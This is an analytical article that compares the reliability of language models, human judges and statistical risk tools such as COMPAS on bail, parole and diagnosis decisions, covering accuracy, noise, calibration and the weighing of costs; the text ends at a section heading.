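# Are language models' moral judgements reliable enough for high-stakes decisions? A comparison with people and predictive models

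## What it means for a moral judgement to be reliable

A high-stakes decision is one that can seriously affect someone's liberty, health, livelihood or life. Magistrates make such decisions when they choose whether a person charged with an offence waits for trial at home or in jail, and doctors make them when two patients need the same intensive-care bed. These decisions depend partly on facts, often about the future and not yet known, and partly on moral judgement, which here means a verdict on what ought to be done or who is to blame. People have always made them, and for decades statistical tools have helped. Now people can also consult a language model, such as GPT-5 or Claude, which is a general-purpose system trained on large amounts of text that answers questions in words. Whether language models judge reliably enough for this work is a question about evidence, but we first need to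 distinguish the several properties that "reliable" covers, because a decision maker can have one without the others.

### What each decision maker takes in and gives out

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk tools in criminal courts, divides a human judge's inputs into three kinds. The first is recorded facts, such as age, charge and criminal history. The second is case-specific facts that never reach a database, such as signs of remorse or a gang tattoo. The third is noise, such as the judge's own tiredness. The judge can ask for more information before making a decision, and usually gives reasons for the decision.

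A predictive model is a statistical tool built for one task, and it uses only recorded facts to produce a score. Most of the tools now used in courts are fairly simple. The Public Safety Assessment, which many US courts use before trial, adds up points for nine factors, and its designers seem to have set the points by fitting a standard regression and rounding the results to whole numbers. COMPAS, a commercial reoffending score, also appears to be roughly linear. The same facts always produce the same score, which estimates what will happen and doesn't include a judgement about what to do.

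A language model responds to text with more text, which may be a yes, a number, a page of reasons or a refusal. Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2023), in *Promises and pitfalls of AI for legal applications*, point out that minor changes of phrasing can change this output a lot, so a model's verdict is always a verdict on one particular description of the case. For example, Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models*, gave GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 90B and Mistral NeMo short descriptions of 1,000 Florida defendants and asked whether each person would commit another crime within two years, the same question that earlier researchers had put to lay people. When they added photographs, GPT-4o refused to answer most of the time until they told it that it was a judge.

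### Who already consults them

The best evidence on judges' use of AI comes from the United States. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) wrote to a random sample of 502 federal judges in December 2025, and 112 replied. Just over 60% had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, 22.4% did so weekly or daily, and 28.6% had used ChatGPT. They used AI mainly for legal research. Only five of the 110 judges who answered the relevant question (4.5%) said they used it to inform decisions, and two (1.8%) to make them. Because only 22% of the sample replied, keen users or firm objectors could easily be over-represented.

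Research also influences decisions more than the survey's categories suggest, since whoever summarises the precedents affects what the judge thinks about. One respondent described a law clerk who, out of curiosity, had an AI tool write a legal memo, and ten of the eleven cases it cited did not exist. Some judges also use AI in the courtroom. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) describes how Anthony Porcelli, a Florida magistrate judge, used an AI tool during a hearing to research a question that had just come up.

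The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that 72% of doctors used at least one AI application in their practice. The share using AI to summarise research and standards of care rose from 13% in 2024 to 39%, and the share using it to help with diagnosis rose from 12% to 17%. These figures cover all kinds of AI tools, though summarising research is a typical use of language models.

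The evidence on officials is weaker. *AI use surges among policymakers* (Hawkins, 2026), an article on the news site Axios, reports a survey of 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff in which 27% said that AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% a year earlier. ITIF's *Over 70% of Public Servants Worldwide Use AI* (2026) describes a Google-sponsored index that draws on 3,335 public servants in ten countries. The European Commission's *GenAI in EU public administrations* (2026), based on 31 interviews, mentions using AI to draft emails, summarise reports and flag compliance issues. So consulting AI is common, but openly delegating the decision to it looks rare, at least among the federal judges, who were asked about it directly.

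### Prediction and weighing

Bail is a convenient example of a high-stakes decision because its two parts are easy to see. One is predicting how likely a person is to reoffend if released. The other is weighing the harm of jailing someone who would have stayed out of trouble against the harm of releasing someone who goes on to hurt somebody.

Let p be the probability of reoffending. Let C_FP be the cost of a needless detention (a false positive) and C_FN the cost of a harmful release (a false negative). Detaining the person is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Releasing the person is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. Detention has the lower expected cost when

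(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN,

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* derives the same kind of threshold for trial verdicts. If convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the court should convict only if the probability of guilt is above 0.9. If the two mistakes are equally bad, as they may be in a civil suit, the threshold is 0.5.

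Suppose two magistrates, Reyes and Holt, hear the same bail case and both put the risk at 0.30. Reyes thinks a harmful release is three times as bad as a needless detention. Weights of 3 and 1 give a detention threshold of 1/(1 + 3) = 0.25, so Reyes detains. Holt thinks the two mistakes are equally bad, which gives a threshold of 0.5, so Holt releases. They agree on every fact about the defendant, so a better predictive model would not resolve their disagreement, which is about how bad each mistake is.

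Researchers who study real bail decisions build this in. *Discrimination Against Immigrants in the Criminal Justice System* (2022) models each judge as having a personal release threshold on top of a personal prediction. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) puts the weighing into a single constant, the cost of a detention measured in crimes prevented. (The bookkeeping differs slightly: that constant applies to every detention, needless or not. The result is still a cut-off on p.)

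The formula counts the harm done by mistakes but leaves out the benefits of getting a case right, which fuller versions include. That harm also varies between people. One defendant may lose a job over three weeks in jail while another loses very little, so the threshold ought to vary with the person. Judges may also care about deterrence or retribution, neither of which is a prediction error. And the law often settles which harms may count. In the jurisdiction that *Simple rules for complex decisions* (2017) examines, judges setting bail may consider the risk that a defendant will skip court but not the danger to the public. In 1971 the legal scholar Laurence Tribe raised a broader worry, that numbers would lead jurors to see their role as mechanical and forget its humanising function. The usual reply is that a threshold can vary with the circumstances of each case. That seems a fair but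 incomplete answer, and it relies on someone actually varying the threshold.

Even so, separating the prediction from the weighing helps show what each decision maker contributes. A predictive model supplies only p. Whoever then decides that 0.35 counts as "high risk" has chosen a cost ratio, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi rightly call that choice normative rather than empirical. A language model asked "should this man be released?" combines the prediction and the weighing in one answer, and doesn't give the probability or the cost ratio unless somebody asks.

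### Accuracy, agreement, consistency, calibration

Accuracy is the share of cases in which a verdict matches an independent standard, such as the law or an outcome label (the recorded event researchers use to check a prediction, such as an arrest within two years). A tool can be highly accurate and still be useless. If fewer than 5% of defendants reoffend, a tool that never predicts reoffending is right more than 95% of the time, but it doesn't help the court identify which defendants are likely to reoffend.

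Agreement is how often two decision makers give the same verdict, whether or not it is right. Mallari and colleagues calculated it without using the arrest records. Agreement is only loosely connected to accuracy, though high agreement with people is easy to mistake for it. Two decision makers who are each right about 65% of yes-or-no cases might agree on every case, or on as few as 30% of them.

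Consistency means giving the same verdict when nothing relevant to the case has changed. The main difficulty is deciding which changes are relevant. Calibration means that stated confidence matches how often the verdict proves right, so about 10% of the people to whom a tool assigns a 10% risk reoffend. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that very few validation studies of risk tools report calibration. This omission matters because the threshold rule depends on it. If only 15% of the people Reyes rates at 0.30 would reoffend, Reyes is detaining people whose true risk is too low to justify detention by Reyes's own values.

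### Bias and noise

Errors come in two forms. Bias is error that leans the same way on average. Noise is unwanted variation between verdicts that should be identical. When the verdict is a quantity, such as a prison term, the two add up exactly:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Here bias is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation of the verdicts. Each error equals the average error plus that verdict's departure from the average verdict. Squaring this sum and taking the mean gives the equation, because the departures average to zero and so the cross term vanishes.

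Suppose the right sentence for a certain burglary is 24 months, and three judges each hear three identical cases of it.

| Judge's habit | Sentences (months) | Bias | Noise² | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives 36 | 36, 36, 36 | 12 | 0 | 144 |
| Scatters around 24 | 18, 24, 30 | 0 | 24 | 24 |
| Scatters around 36 | 30, 36, 42 | 12 | 24 | 168 |

The judge who always gives 36 months is perfectly consistent and wrong by a year every time. The judge who scatters around 24 treats identical burglars differently, which is unfair in its own way, yet has a sixth of the total error. (Squaring is itself a small moral choice: it treats a sentence a year too long as exactly as bad as one a year too short.)

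Language models can be consistent but wrong. In one of the experiments by Mallari and colleagues, Llama 3.2 90B gave the same results on all three runs, but it predicted reoffending more often than the records showed. Repeating the question will not reveal this kind of error.

Individual judges can be fairly consistent and still differ from one another. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied over 22,000 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. For 17 of the 21, a short decision tree based on facts such as age and pending cases reproduced at least 85% of their rulings, after excluding cases that no good model could explain. But the trees differed between magistrates. A single magistrate ruled the same way on similar cases 76% of the time, while two different magistrates did so only about 55% of the time. One pair disagreed in 94%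 of cases with a defendant aged 24 or under. Because defendants do not choose their magistrate, each magistrate's steady personal leaning adds noise to the rulings defendants receive.

The researchers set aside between 2% and 33% of each magistrate's rulings. When they read a sample of the files, they traced every one of these odd rulings to a data error, charges outside the county, or a detail that the magistrate had mentioned but the database lacked. Rulings that look inconsistent in a dataset may therefore reflect details that the judge noticed and the dataset omits.

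### Standards to mark a verdict against

In the sentencing example, the right answer was given. Real moral judgements can't be checked against a known right answer, so researchers use one of four substitutes.

Later outcomes can be used to check the predictive part of a decision, but only imperfectly. An arrest, for example, is not the same thing as a crime. Some outcomes are also never observed because of the decision itself. In the bail data of *Simple rules for complex decisions*, judges set bail for 31% of defendants and fewer than half of those were ever released, so for about one defendant in six nobody knows what release would have led to. The recorded outcome can also be the wrong thing to predict. Kapoor and colleagues describe a tool, sold by the company Optum, that hospitals used to rank patients for extra care by their predicted healthcare costs. Hospitals had historically spent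 less on Black patients, who therefore ranked lower than equally sick white patients. Optum replied that the tool predicted costs accurately, which may well have been true. Finally, outcomes cannot show whether a decision weighed the risk correctly against other considerations. If someone with a 5% risk of reoffending is released and reoffends, the release may still have been the correct decision.

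The law is a better standard where it gives a definite answer, but often it doesn't. Courts have never settled what "beyond a reasonable doubt" means, and some have said that defining it only makes it less clear. Legal answers also change with new judges, precedents and statutes. And a decision can be lawful and still wrong. Before a 2019 court settlement, Harris County set misdemeanour bail by a rigid schedule that tied release to ability to pay. A machine that followed the schedule perfectly would have scored 100% by this standard, even though the schedule kept large numbers of poor defendants in jail.

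Expert consensus would help in assessing whether a moral judgement is reliable, but ethicists disagree deeply. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) review tests of moral reasoning in AI in *Position* and find no shared set of correct answers for these tests to use, so each test's designers write their own. Ethicists may all hold that harm matters but can still reach different verdicts on the same patient, because a utilitarian adds up the harms to everyone, a Kantian refuses to use a person merely as a means whatever the total, and a virtue ethicist asks what a compassionate person would do.

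Agreement with public opinion is the easiest standard of reliability to measure, but also the easiest to misinterpret. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) concedes that for anyone who thinks there are no moral facts, survey data may be the closest available measure of ethical behaviour, but it objects that researchers tend to present sociological facts as ethical ones. Opinion also depends on who is asked and changes over time, so a model could match the public one year and fail to match it a few years later without having changed. Most people can also name a practice that majorities once approved of but that they themselves find indefensible.

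### Whether there is anything to be right about

The lack of an answer key for moral judgements reflects an old dispute in philosophy. Moral realists hold that moral properties exist, so a verdict such as "he ought to be released" can be true or false in much the same way as a statement about the weather. Anti-realists deny this. Some think moral verdicts express attitudes, and others think they hold only relative to a person's or a culture's commitments. No observation settles the dispute. Anti-realists point out that people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about what to do. Realists reply that persistent disagreement doesn't show there is no answer, and that some verdicts, such as that cruelty for fun is wrong, seem as secure as anything people believe.

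*Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) argues that scoring a system on ethics presupposes a ground truth, that experts dispute whether ethics has one, and that such scoring is impossible if moral realism is false. On this view, moral dilemmas make especially bad test questions because they are designed to have no right answer. This is a persuasive objection to a single overall "ethics score", but it does not rule out testing parts of moral judgement separately.

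Whether or not moral realism is true, we can check the prediction behind a decision against the record of outcomes, though that record has faults. We can also measure noise without knowing the right answer. The noise column in the sentencing table would be the same whether the right sentence was 10 months or 50. If a decision maker releases a man on Monday and detains him on identical facts on Tuesday, at least one of those verdicts is wrong by any standard that gives the case a single answer.

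Researchers can also test a verdict conditionally, by checking whether it follows from a stated moral theory. Kierans and colleagues distinguish deriving a verdict correctly in this way from predicting what a given population would say, and they point out that a model could do either without the other. Researchers can check the derivation without agreeing that the theory is true, but the check doesn't show whether the derivation actually produced the verdict, which is what separates moral competence from mere moral performance.

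Researchers can also measure how a model weighs harmful releases against needless detentions. They can give it a series of bail cases that differ only in the stated risk, and find the risk at which its answer changes from release to detain. If that risk is 0.20, the model's verdicts imply, under the threshold formula, that a harmful release is four times as bad as a needless detention. No experiment can show that four is the right ratio, but a legislature or a defence lawyer can dispute it.

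## Accuracy where the outcome can be checked

When a magistrate releases someone because the risk looks low, researchers can check that prediction against what the person does over the next two years. Prediction is therefore the part of a high-stakes decision on which people, predictive models and language models are easiest to compare. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book about two ways of forecasting how patients, students and parolees would fare. In clinical prediction, an expert studies the case and forms an impression, while in actuarial prediction, a formula combines a fixed list of facts in the same way every time. Meehl concluded that the formula almost always beat unguided judgement, according to the psychologist John Monahan in Scientific American's *Will Past Criminals Reoffend?*. Monahan adds that scores of later studies have proved Meehl right. The margin is usually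 modest, though. When William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 such comparisons in 2000, formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and in roughly half of the comparisons the two methods did about equally well.

### Bail, and the outcomes nobody sees

Bail seems an easy place to repeat Meehl's comparison, because US judges make millions of bail decisions a year and each depends on a concrete prediction. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) tried it in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, using court records from New York City. They first had to deal with the selective-labels problem, which arises because the records include outcomes only for defendants whom judges released.

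Released defendants with the same age, charge and record may be a poor guide to what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The judge may have jailed him for something missing from the database, such as a threat he made to a witness in the corridor. If judges often act on such information, the defendants they release pose less risk than jailed defendants with the same recorded details, and a model trained on them will underestimate the risk of those in jail. The algorithm would then seem to outperform the judges partly because its data omit what the judges saw.

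Kleinberg and colleagues avoided part of this problem by using the fact that some judges are more lenient than others, although their cases are similar. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The researchers take the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes are on record, and remove the ten whom the algorithm ranks as riskiest. The remaining 80 are the algorithm's releases. The researchers can then compare the crimes of these 80 with those of the strict judge's 80, without guessing at any unseen outcome.

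They estimate that releasing people in order of predicted risk could have cut crime by up to about a quarter with no more people in jail, or cut jailing by up to about 40% with no more crime. These gains are large, but they come from a simulation that assumes someone follows the ranking. Researchers have since run a randomised trial of a bail score that judges were free to ignore. The method also can't test releasing a larger share of people than the most lenient judge does. If that judge releases 40% of the people who come up, the records don't show how the other 60% would have behaved if released.

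### COMPAS against lay people

Most of this research centres on COMPAS, a commercial score that dates from the 1990s and belongs to the company Equivant. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, officials ask defendants 137 questions after arrest, including whether their parents ever went to jail and how many of their friends take illegal drugs. COMPAS uses the answers to produce a number from 1 to 10, labelled low (1–4), medium (5–7) or high (8–10). Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) reports that courts had used it to assess over a million offenders.

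Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, tested whether the risk-prediction software COMPAS was more accurate than ordinary people. They recruited 400 participants on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and showed each 50 short descriptions of real defendants from Broward County, Florida. Each description gave the defendant's sex, age, current charge and earlier adult and juvenile offences. Participants answered yes or no to whether the defendant would commit another crime within two years, and 20 participants judged each of the 1,000 defendants. Individuals were right 62% of the time and COMPAS 65%. The majority vote of the 20 was slightly more accurate than COMPAS.

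With 1,000 defendants, an accuracy of 65% has a margin of error of about three points in either direction, so a gap this small means little. The more informative result is that a simple equation using only age and number of prior convictions nearly matched COMPAS with its 137 inputs. One could conclude that COMPAS is a poor tool. But if amateurs, a commercial product and a two-variable equation all end up within a few points of one another, the likelier explanation is that the facts on file don't determine who will reoffend, and that age and past convictions already carry most of what they have to offer. (Whether COMPAS's mistakes fall fairly on Black and white defendants is a separate dispute.)

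People who build and study risk tools objected to the paper. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, several of whom worked for the US courts, published a rejoinder, which pointed out that a courtroom has one judge rather than 20 people voting. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) reran the experiment in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, suspecting that the original design had made the task easy for amateurs. Participants learned after every answer whether it was right, while judges may wait years to find out or never do. The descriptions contained five facts, nearly all of them useful, while a real case file contains a lot of irrelevant information. And 48% of the defendants reoffended, so someone who expected about half of them to do so was already close to the true rate.

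Lin and colleagues varied each of these conditions and collected 32,250 predictions from 645 people. Under the original conditions, they replicated the earlier result, with people right 64% of the time and COMPAS 65%. They then asked only about violent crime, for which police rearrested just 11% of the same defendants. COMPAS was right 89% of the time, people who received feedback 83%, and people who received none 60%. The people without feedback did worse because they kept overestimating the risk, even though the researchers had repeatedly told them the true rate.

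Answering "no" for every defendant would also have been 89% accurate, so Lin and colleagues also measured how well each method ranked people by risk. The usual measure, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffended has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen person who didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Ranking can also be measured by the share of eventual reoffenders who are in the half of the group that a method rates riskiest. In one set of records from a southwestern state, with ten extra facts per person about matters such as work and drinking, the half that participants rated riskiest contained 58% of the people who went back to prison, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random. The figure was 74% for LSI-R, another widely used tool, and 80% for a regression that the researchers fitted. The extra facts improved the regression's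 ranking but made little difference to the participants'.

Farid replied in Scientific American that the feedback had stood in for experience, since judges and probation officers build up knowledge over years. I doubt that experience helps judges much, and so does Monahan, because the selective-labels problem affects what judges learn as much as it affects researchers' data. A judge who jails someone never learns what that person would have done outside. Dressel's reply is harder to answer. She pointed out that tools that are 65 to 70% accurate are a weak basis for keeping someone in jail for weeks before trial, even if they beat people. Her point is compatible with everything Lin and colleagues found.

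### The New York parole board

In *An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions*, Laqueur and Copus (2022) studied officials making real decisions, whereas the participants in these experiments were not judges and were not deciding anything. A parole board decides whether to release a prisoner who has served the minimum sentence. Between 2012 and 2015 the New York board held hearings for 19,713 people. Laqueur and Copus trained a model on 4,168 men who were released, using 91 variables from administrative records, such as age, sentence, time in prison and arrest history. The model, called a Super Learner, is a weighted blend of several standard statistical methods. The software fits each method on nine-tenths of the data and tests its predictions on the remaining tenth, repeating this until it has used every tenth for testing. It then gives more weight to the methods that predicted better.

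Since the board released only about a fifth of applicants, most outcomes were missing. Laqueur and Copus looked for signs that the board had spotted dangers that weren't in the database. If it had, the people it turned down should have been refused at later hearings more often than their records implied, but they weren't. The researchers also followed 6,784 men whom the board had refused but who left prison when their sentences ran out. The model predicted their overall arrests accurately and slightly underestimated their arrests for violent felonies. These men were older when they left than at their hearings, and people reoffend less as they age, so this check slightly favours the model. A third check used releases from 2017, when the board released 31% of applicants instead of the usual 20%, and so must have released some people whom it would previously have kept in prison. The model predicted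 their violent crime accurately and slightly underestimated their other crime.

The model therefore underestimates risk somewhat, but not by enough to overturn the main result. Laqueur and Copus estimate that the board could have more than doubled its release rate without any increase in arrests, even if the men it refused were twice as dangerous as predicted. It could instead have released the same number of people and roughly halved the arrests. The board was keeping many low-risk men in prison and releasing a fair number of high-risk ones.

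### Language models and the 1,000 defendants

In an early test of language models on this task, described in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), researchers turned COMPAS records into short descriptions and showed the models 50 of them with the outcomes attached before asking about new defendants. Mallari and colleagues made the most complete comparison with people. They asked GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 90B and Mistral NeMo, without worked examples, about the same 1,000 defendants that Dressel and Farid had used. Each defendant already had a COMPAS score, 20 lay judgements and a record of arrests over two years, so the researchers could compare the language models, COMPAS and people on identical cases.

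On average, the language models' accuracy was within two percentage points of COMPAS's. The best model nearly matched COMPAS, but only when the description included the defendant's race. This is a respectable result for systems not trained for the task, but an equation with two variables achieves similar accuracy, so the result mainly confirms that the highest achievable accuracy on this task is low.

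Police records showed that 47.6% of the defendants reoffended, and COMPAS and the lay majority each answered "yes" for a similar share. All three language models answered "yes" too often, most of all for Hispanic defendants. *Human Experts and AI Models in Offender Risk Assessment*, a pilot study on invented cases, similarly found that AI models gave consistently higher risk scores than human experts. The models' assessments emphasised fixed facts about a person's history, while the experts gave weight to recent improvement and the prospects for rehabilitation.

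Mallari and colleagues also found that the language models gave the same verdict as the lay majority for 83 to 87% of defendants, but matched COMPAS for only 60 to 67%. Suppose a language model and the lay majority are each right 65% of the time and agree on 85% of cases. Because they are equally accurate, each is right on half of the 15% where they disagree. They are therefore both right on 57.5% of cases and both wrong on 27.5%, so the lay majority also makes nearly four-fifths of the model's mistakes. The same calculation for COMPAS, with 64% agreement, gives about half. If a judge makes the same mistakes as lay people, a second opinion from a language model of this generation would repeat most of them.

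This probably helps to explain what happened when the researchers added other verdicts to the prompt. They included the 20 lay judgements, the COMPAS score, or both. The prompt attributed the lay judgements to "expert judges", but calling them lay people instead made little difference. All of these additions made the language models more accurate and reduced the number of "yes" answers, and the COMPAS score helped more than the human verdicts did. The models then beat the lay majority for white and Hispanic defendants. They also improved for Black defendants but did not overtake the lay majority. COMPAS added more information because it uses answers that the short descriptions leave out and makes mistakes about different people.

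In another experiment, the researchers attached to each description a photograph of somebody else who fit the defendant's demographics. The photo added no real information, so it should have changed nothing. But GPT-4o and Llama answered "yes" less often, and they became more accurate for white and Hispanic defendants. Blank placeholder images and randomly assigned photos had almost the same effect. Mallari and colleagues conclude that the mere presence of an image changed the verdicts. That may be right, but the researchers also told the models, only in the runs with images, that they were a judge in charge of deciding the likelihood of reoffending. This instruction could have caused some or all of the change. Under either explanation, the models changed their answers because of something unrelated to the defendant, which is a concern for anyone hoping to use them.

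In the other experiment, they added a paragraph that earlier researchers had found to reduce discrimination in a Claude model. It said that considering race, gender, age or any other protected characteristic would be illegal, and asked the model to decide as though it had seen a version of the profile without them. GPT-4o's accuracy mostly held steady or improved. Llama answered "yes" far less often, and its accuracy fell too. Mistral NeMo became less accurate on Black defendants, and its results for Hispanic defendants were mixed. Refusals also became more common. Some loss of accuracy is to be expected, since the paragraph told the models to ignore age, one of the two facts with which Dressel and Farid nearly matched COMPAS. But the effects differed so much among the three models that a court couldn't assume a safeguard tested on one would work on another.

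Mallari and colleagues conclude that language models are the wrong tools for predicting reoffending. Their evidence is good for the models they tested, but it has limits, most of which they acknowledge. They compared the models with online workers because no judges' predictions exist for these defendants. They used a prompt written for people, and the models might do better with prompts designed for them. The outcome label is arrest, and as Sharad Goel, one of Lin's co-authors, told Scientific American, rearrest for low-level crime depends on where police are working, which is disproportionately in minority neighbourhoods. The models are also old. GPT-4o came out in 2024, and OpenAI has since released several much stronger generations.

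### Newer models and fuller files

In *Computational Clinical Judgment*, Laqueur and Copus (2026) gave seven language models the transcripts of 113 parole hearings and asked for each person's risk of rearrest. They compared the answers with those of a statistical model trained on 91 recorded facts about each of 4,000 past cases. GPT-5 beat the statistical model, although nobody had trained it on arrest outcomes for this purpose. In Meehl's terms, a language model is a hybrid because it processes every case by algorithm, as a formula does, but can also use general knowledge and rare details, as a clinician does.

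This study is the best evidence so far that a language model can predict reoffending better than a serious statistical tool, but it is small. If a method classified 70% of 113 people correctly, the margin of error would be about plus or minus eight points, far more than the three-point gap between COMPAS and individual lay people in Dressel and Farid's experiment. Comparing two methods on the same people reduces the uncertainty somewhat. When researchers test seven models, part of the best one's lead is also likely to be luck. I would want to see the result repeated on a thousand transcripts before relying on it.

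The two methods also used different evidence. The statistical model had the administrative record, while GPT-5 had the transcript of the conversation in which the prisoner explained the crime, described plans for work and housing, and answered the board's questions. GPT-5's advantage may therefore come more from the transcript than from greater skill in weighing facts. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) reports a result consistent with this explanation. Researchers asked a language model to predict reoffending from ordinary tabular facts about defendants, hoping that its general knowledge about crime would add something. Once they had accounted for those facts, its predictions explained nothing further. So a conventional model seems to extract what there is when the evidence fits in a table, and language models look more useful when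 it doesn't. That would matter in practice, because the details that led Harris County magistrates to depart from their usual rulings were often the kind that the database lacked.

In medicine, language models now have a much larger lead over the people they are compared with. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), which accompanied a paper in Science in October, describes MAI-DxO, a system that runs several AI agents as a panel of doctors. The agents question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the system was right 83% of the time, against 36% for generalist doctors with reference materials. Park (2026), on the Korean news site iNews24, reports that there were 304 of these cases and that doctors without reference materials solved 22% of them. On more typical emergency cases, the system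 scored 80% against 47%. The best results came with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and Sizov (2026), on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, notes that much of the improvement came from these stronger underlying models and not from the panel arrangement. The doctors worked alone on cases that a hospital would normally pass to specialists, and no real patient's health was at stake. But Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) covered another Science paper in April that used actual emergency-room cases from a Boston hospital. An OpenAI reasoning model matched and often outperformed doctors there too. These figures don't measure the same skill as the 65% for reoffending. A patient already has the disease when the doctor makes the diagnosis, so enough evidence can settle the question, but no evidence can yet settle what a defendant will do next year.

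### Whether the stated probability can be trusted

Most of these tests measure whether a "yes" or "no" answer, or a ranking, is correct. But to apply the bail threshold, Reyes, the magistrate who detains defendants above a risk of 0.25, needs a probability that is about right.

*Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) tested 17 language models on US census records, which include the outcome for everyone, so the selective-labels problem doesn't arise. The main task described a person by ten facts, such as age and occupation, and asked whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. Ten facts can't settle this, so a good answer is a probability that reflects the uncertainty.

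They obtained the probability in two ways. A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next piece of text, so the researchers offered two answers, A and B, and read off how much probability the model gave to each letter. If A stands for the higher income, the risk score is

r = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B)).

They also asked directly for a number between 0 and 1. To measure calibration, they sorted the scores into ten bins and compared the average score in each bin with the share of people in it who earned more than $50,000. They then averaged the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more people. This average is the calibration error, which is 0 for perfectly calibrated scores.

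| Model | AUC (two-letter method) | Calibration error (two-letter method) | Calibration error (asked for a number) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, instruction-tuned | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3 70B, instruction-tuned | 0.86 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Logistic regression | 0.79 | 0.03 | – |
| XGBoost | 0.90 | 0.00 | – |

The language models ranked people well. Most of them beat a plain logistic regression, though none matched XGBoost, a stronger statistical method. The comparison favours the two statistical models in one respect, because they had learned from 1.5 million census records and the language models from none. With the two-letter method, however, the language models' probabilities were far off. This seems to be partly due to instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant that follows requests. Raw models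 gave scores clustered around 0.5, while tuned models gave scores closer to 0 or 1, even when the facts supplied were too thin to support any confidence. Llama 3 70B ranked people equally well before and after tuning, with an AUC of 0.86, but it went from slightly underconfident to overconfident by 22 percentage points.

Asking for a numerical probability helped most of the tuned models, and GPT-4o mini became nearly as well calibrated as the regression. But it barely helped Llama 3 70B, and the best-calibrated language model varied across five census tasks. A user therefore can't know whether a model's probabilities are well calibrated on a new task without checking them against outcomes.

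A model that ranks defendants perfectly but misstates their risk would still lead Reyes to detain or release the wrong people. Where records exist, a simple fix is to replace each score with the share of past defendants with that score who reoffended. But in bail and parole, the only such records cover people someone chose to release, so the selective-labels problem returns.

Newer models may have the same weakness. *HARBOR* (2025) describes a test in which language models used health measurements, behaviour and questionnaires to estimate people's self-rated mood on a seven-point scale from severe depression to mania. GPT-5.2 ranked people almost as well as a regularised logistic regression, with a rank correlation of 0.81 against 0.85, but it named the exact level only 23% of the time, against 54% for the regression. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did slightly better on the exact level, at 27%, but much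 worse on the ranking, with a correlation of 0.42. The test measured mood levels rather than probabilities of reoffending, but a doctor who acts only above a certain level would have the same problem as Reyes.

### What a correct prediction leaves open

Two equally accurate tools can do very different amounts of harm. Suppose each tool classifies 1,000 defendants and is right about 650, and the court detains everyone marked as a future reoffender. Tool A wrongly detains 250 people and wrongly releases 100, while tool B wrongly detains 100 and wrongly releases 250. Holt, who thinks the two mistakes are equally bad, has no reason to prefer either tool. Reyes counts each harmful release as three needless detentions, which gives tool A a harm total of 250 + 3 × 100 = 550 and tool B a total of 100 + 3 × 250 = 850. A third magistrate who reversed Reyes's weights would get 850 for tool A and 550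 for tool B, and would choose tool B.

*The Contextual Imperative* (2026) criticises the use of accuracy and AUC to assess language models for forensic work, because neither measure distinguishes between locking someone up unnecessarily and endangering the public. The language models that Mallari and colleagues tested leaned towards tool A. A court that detained everyone for whom the models answered "yes" would have adopted a fairly severe attitude to risk without anyone having argued for it. The models were asked only for a prediction, and nothing in the results suggests that they weighed the two harms.

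Accuracy matters to moral judgement because good values can't make up for a bad estimate. A magistrate who wants to avoid needless detention will still cause a lot of it if they estimate every defendant's risk at twice its true level. But a gap between a person's decisions and a model's predictions doesn't by itself show that the person predicted badly. Laqueur and Copus acknowledge this in their parole study. New York's board may lawfully consider more than risk, and critics say it often refuses parole because of the seriousness of the original crime. A commissioner who keeps a low-risk murderer in prison may know that the risk is low but think he deserves to stay. One can object to that on moral grounds, but a better risk score would not change the commissioner's mind.

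Researchers can sometimes use the records to distinguish bad prediction from unusual values. The economist Ashesh Rambachan tested whether New York City judges' bail decisions could be explained by accurate beliefs about risk combined with any consistent way of weighing the costs. According to Courthouse News, he estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes about who was likely to misbehave, so their decisions could not be explained this way. The test does not show whether the other judges misjudged the risk or weighed it in a way that somebody else would reject.

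## Language models and judges deciding the same legal cases

No later event shows whether a ruling on a point of law was right, in the way that arrest records can show whether a prediction came true. To test such rulings, researchers write a case in which they think the law gives a clear answer, then vary details that should make no difference. Legal scholars ran several of these experiments on judges before language models became widely available, using materials that included briefs, statutes and precedents. Other researchers have since given the same materials to language models.

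### A war-crimes appeal

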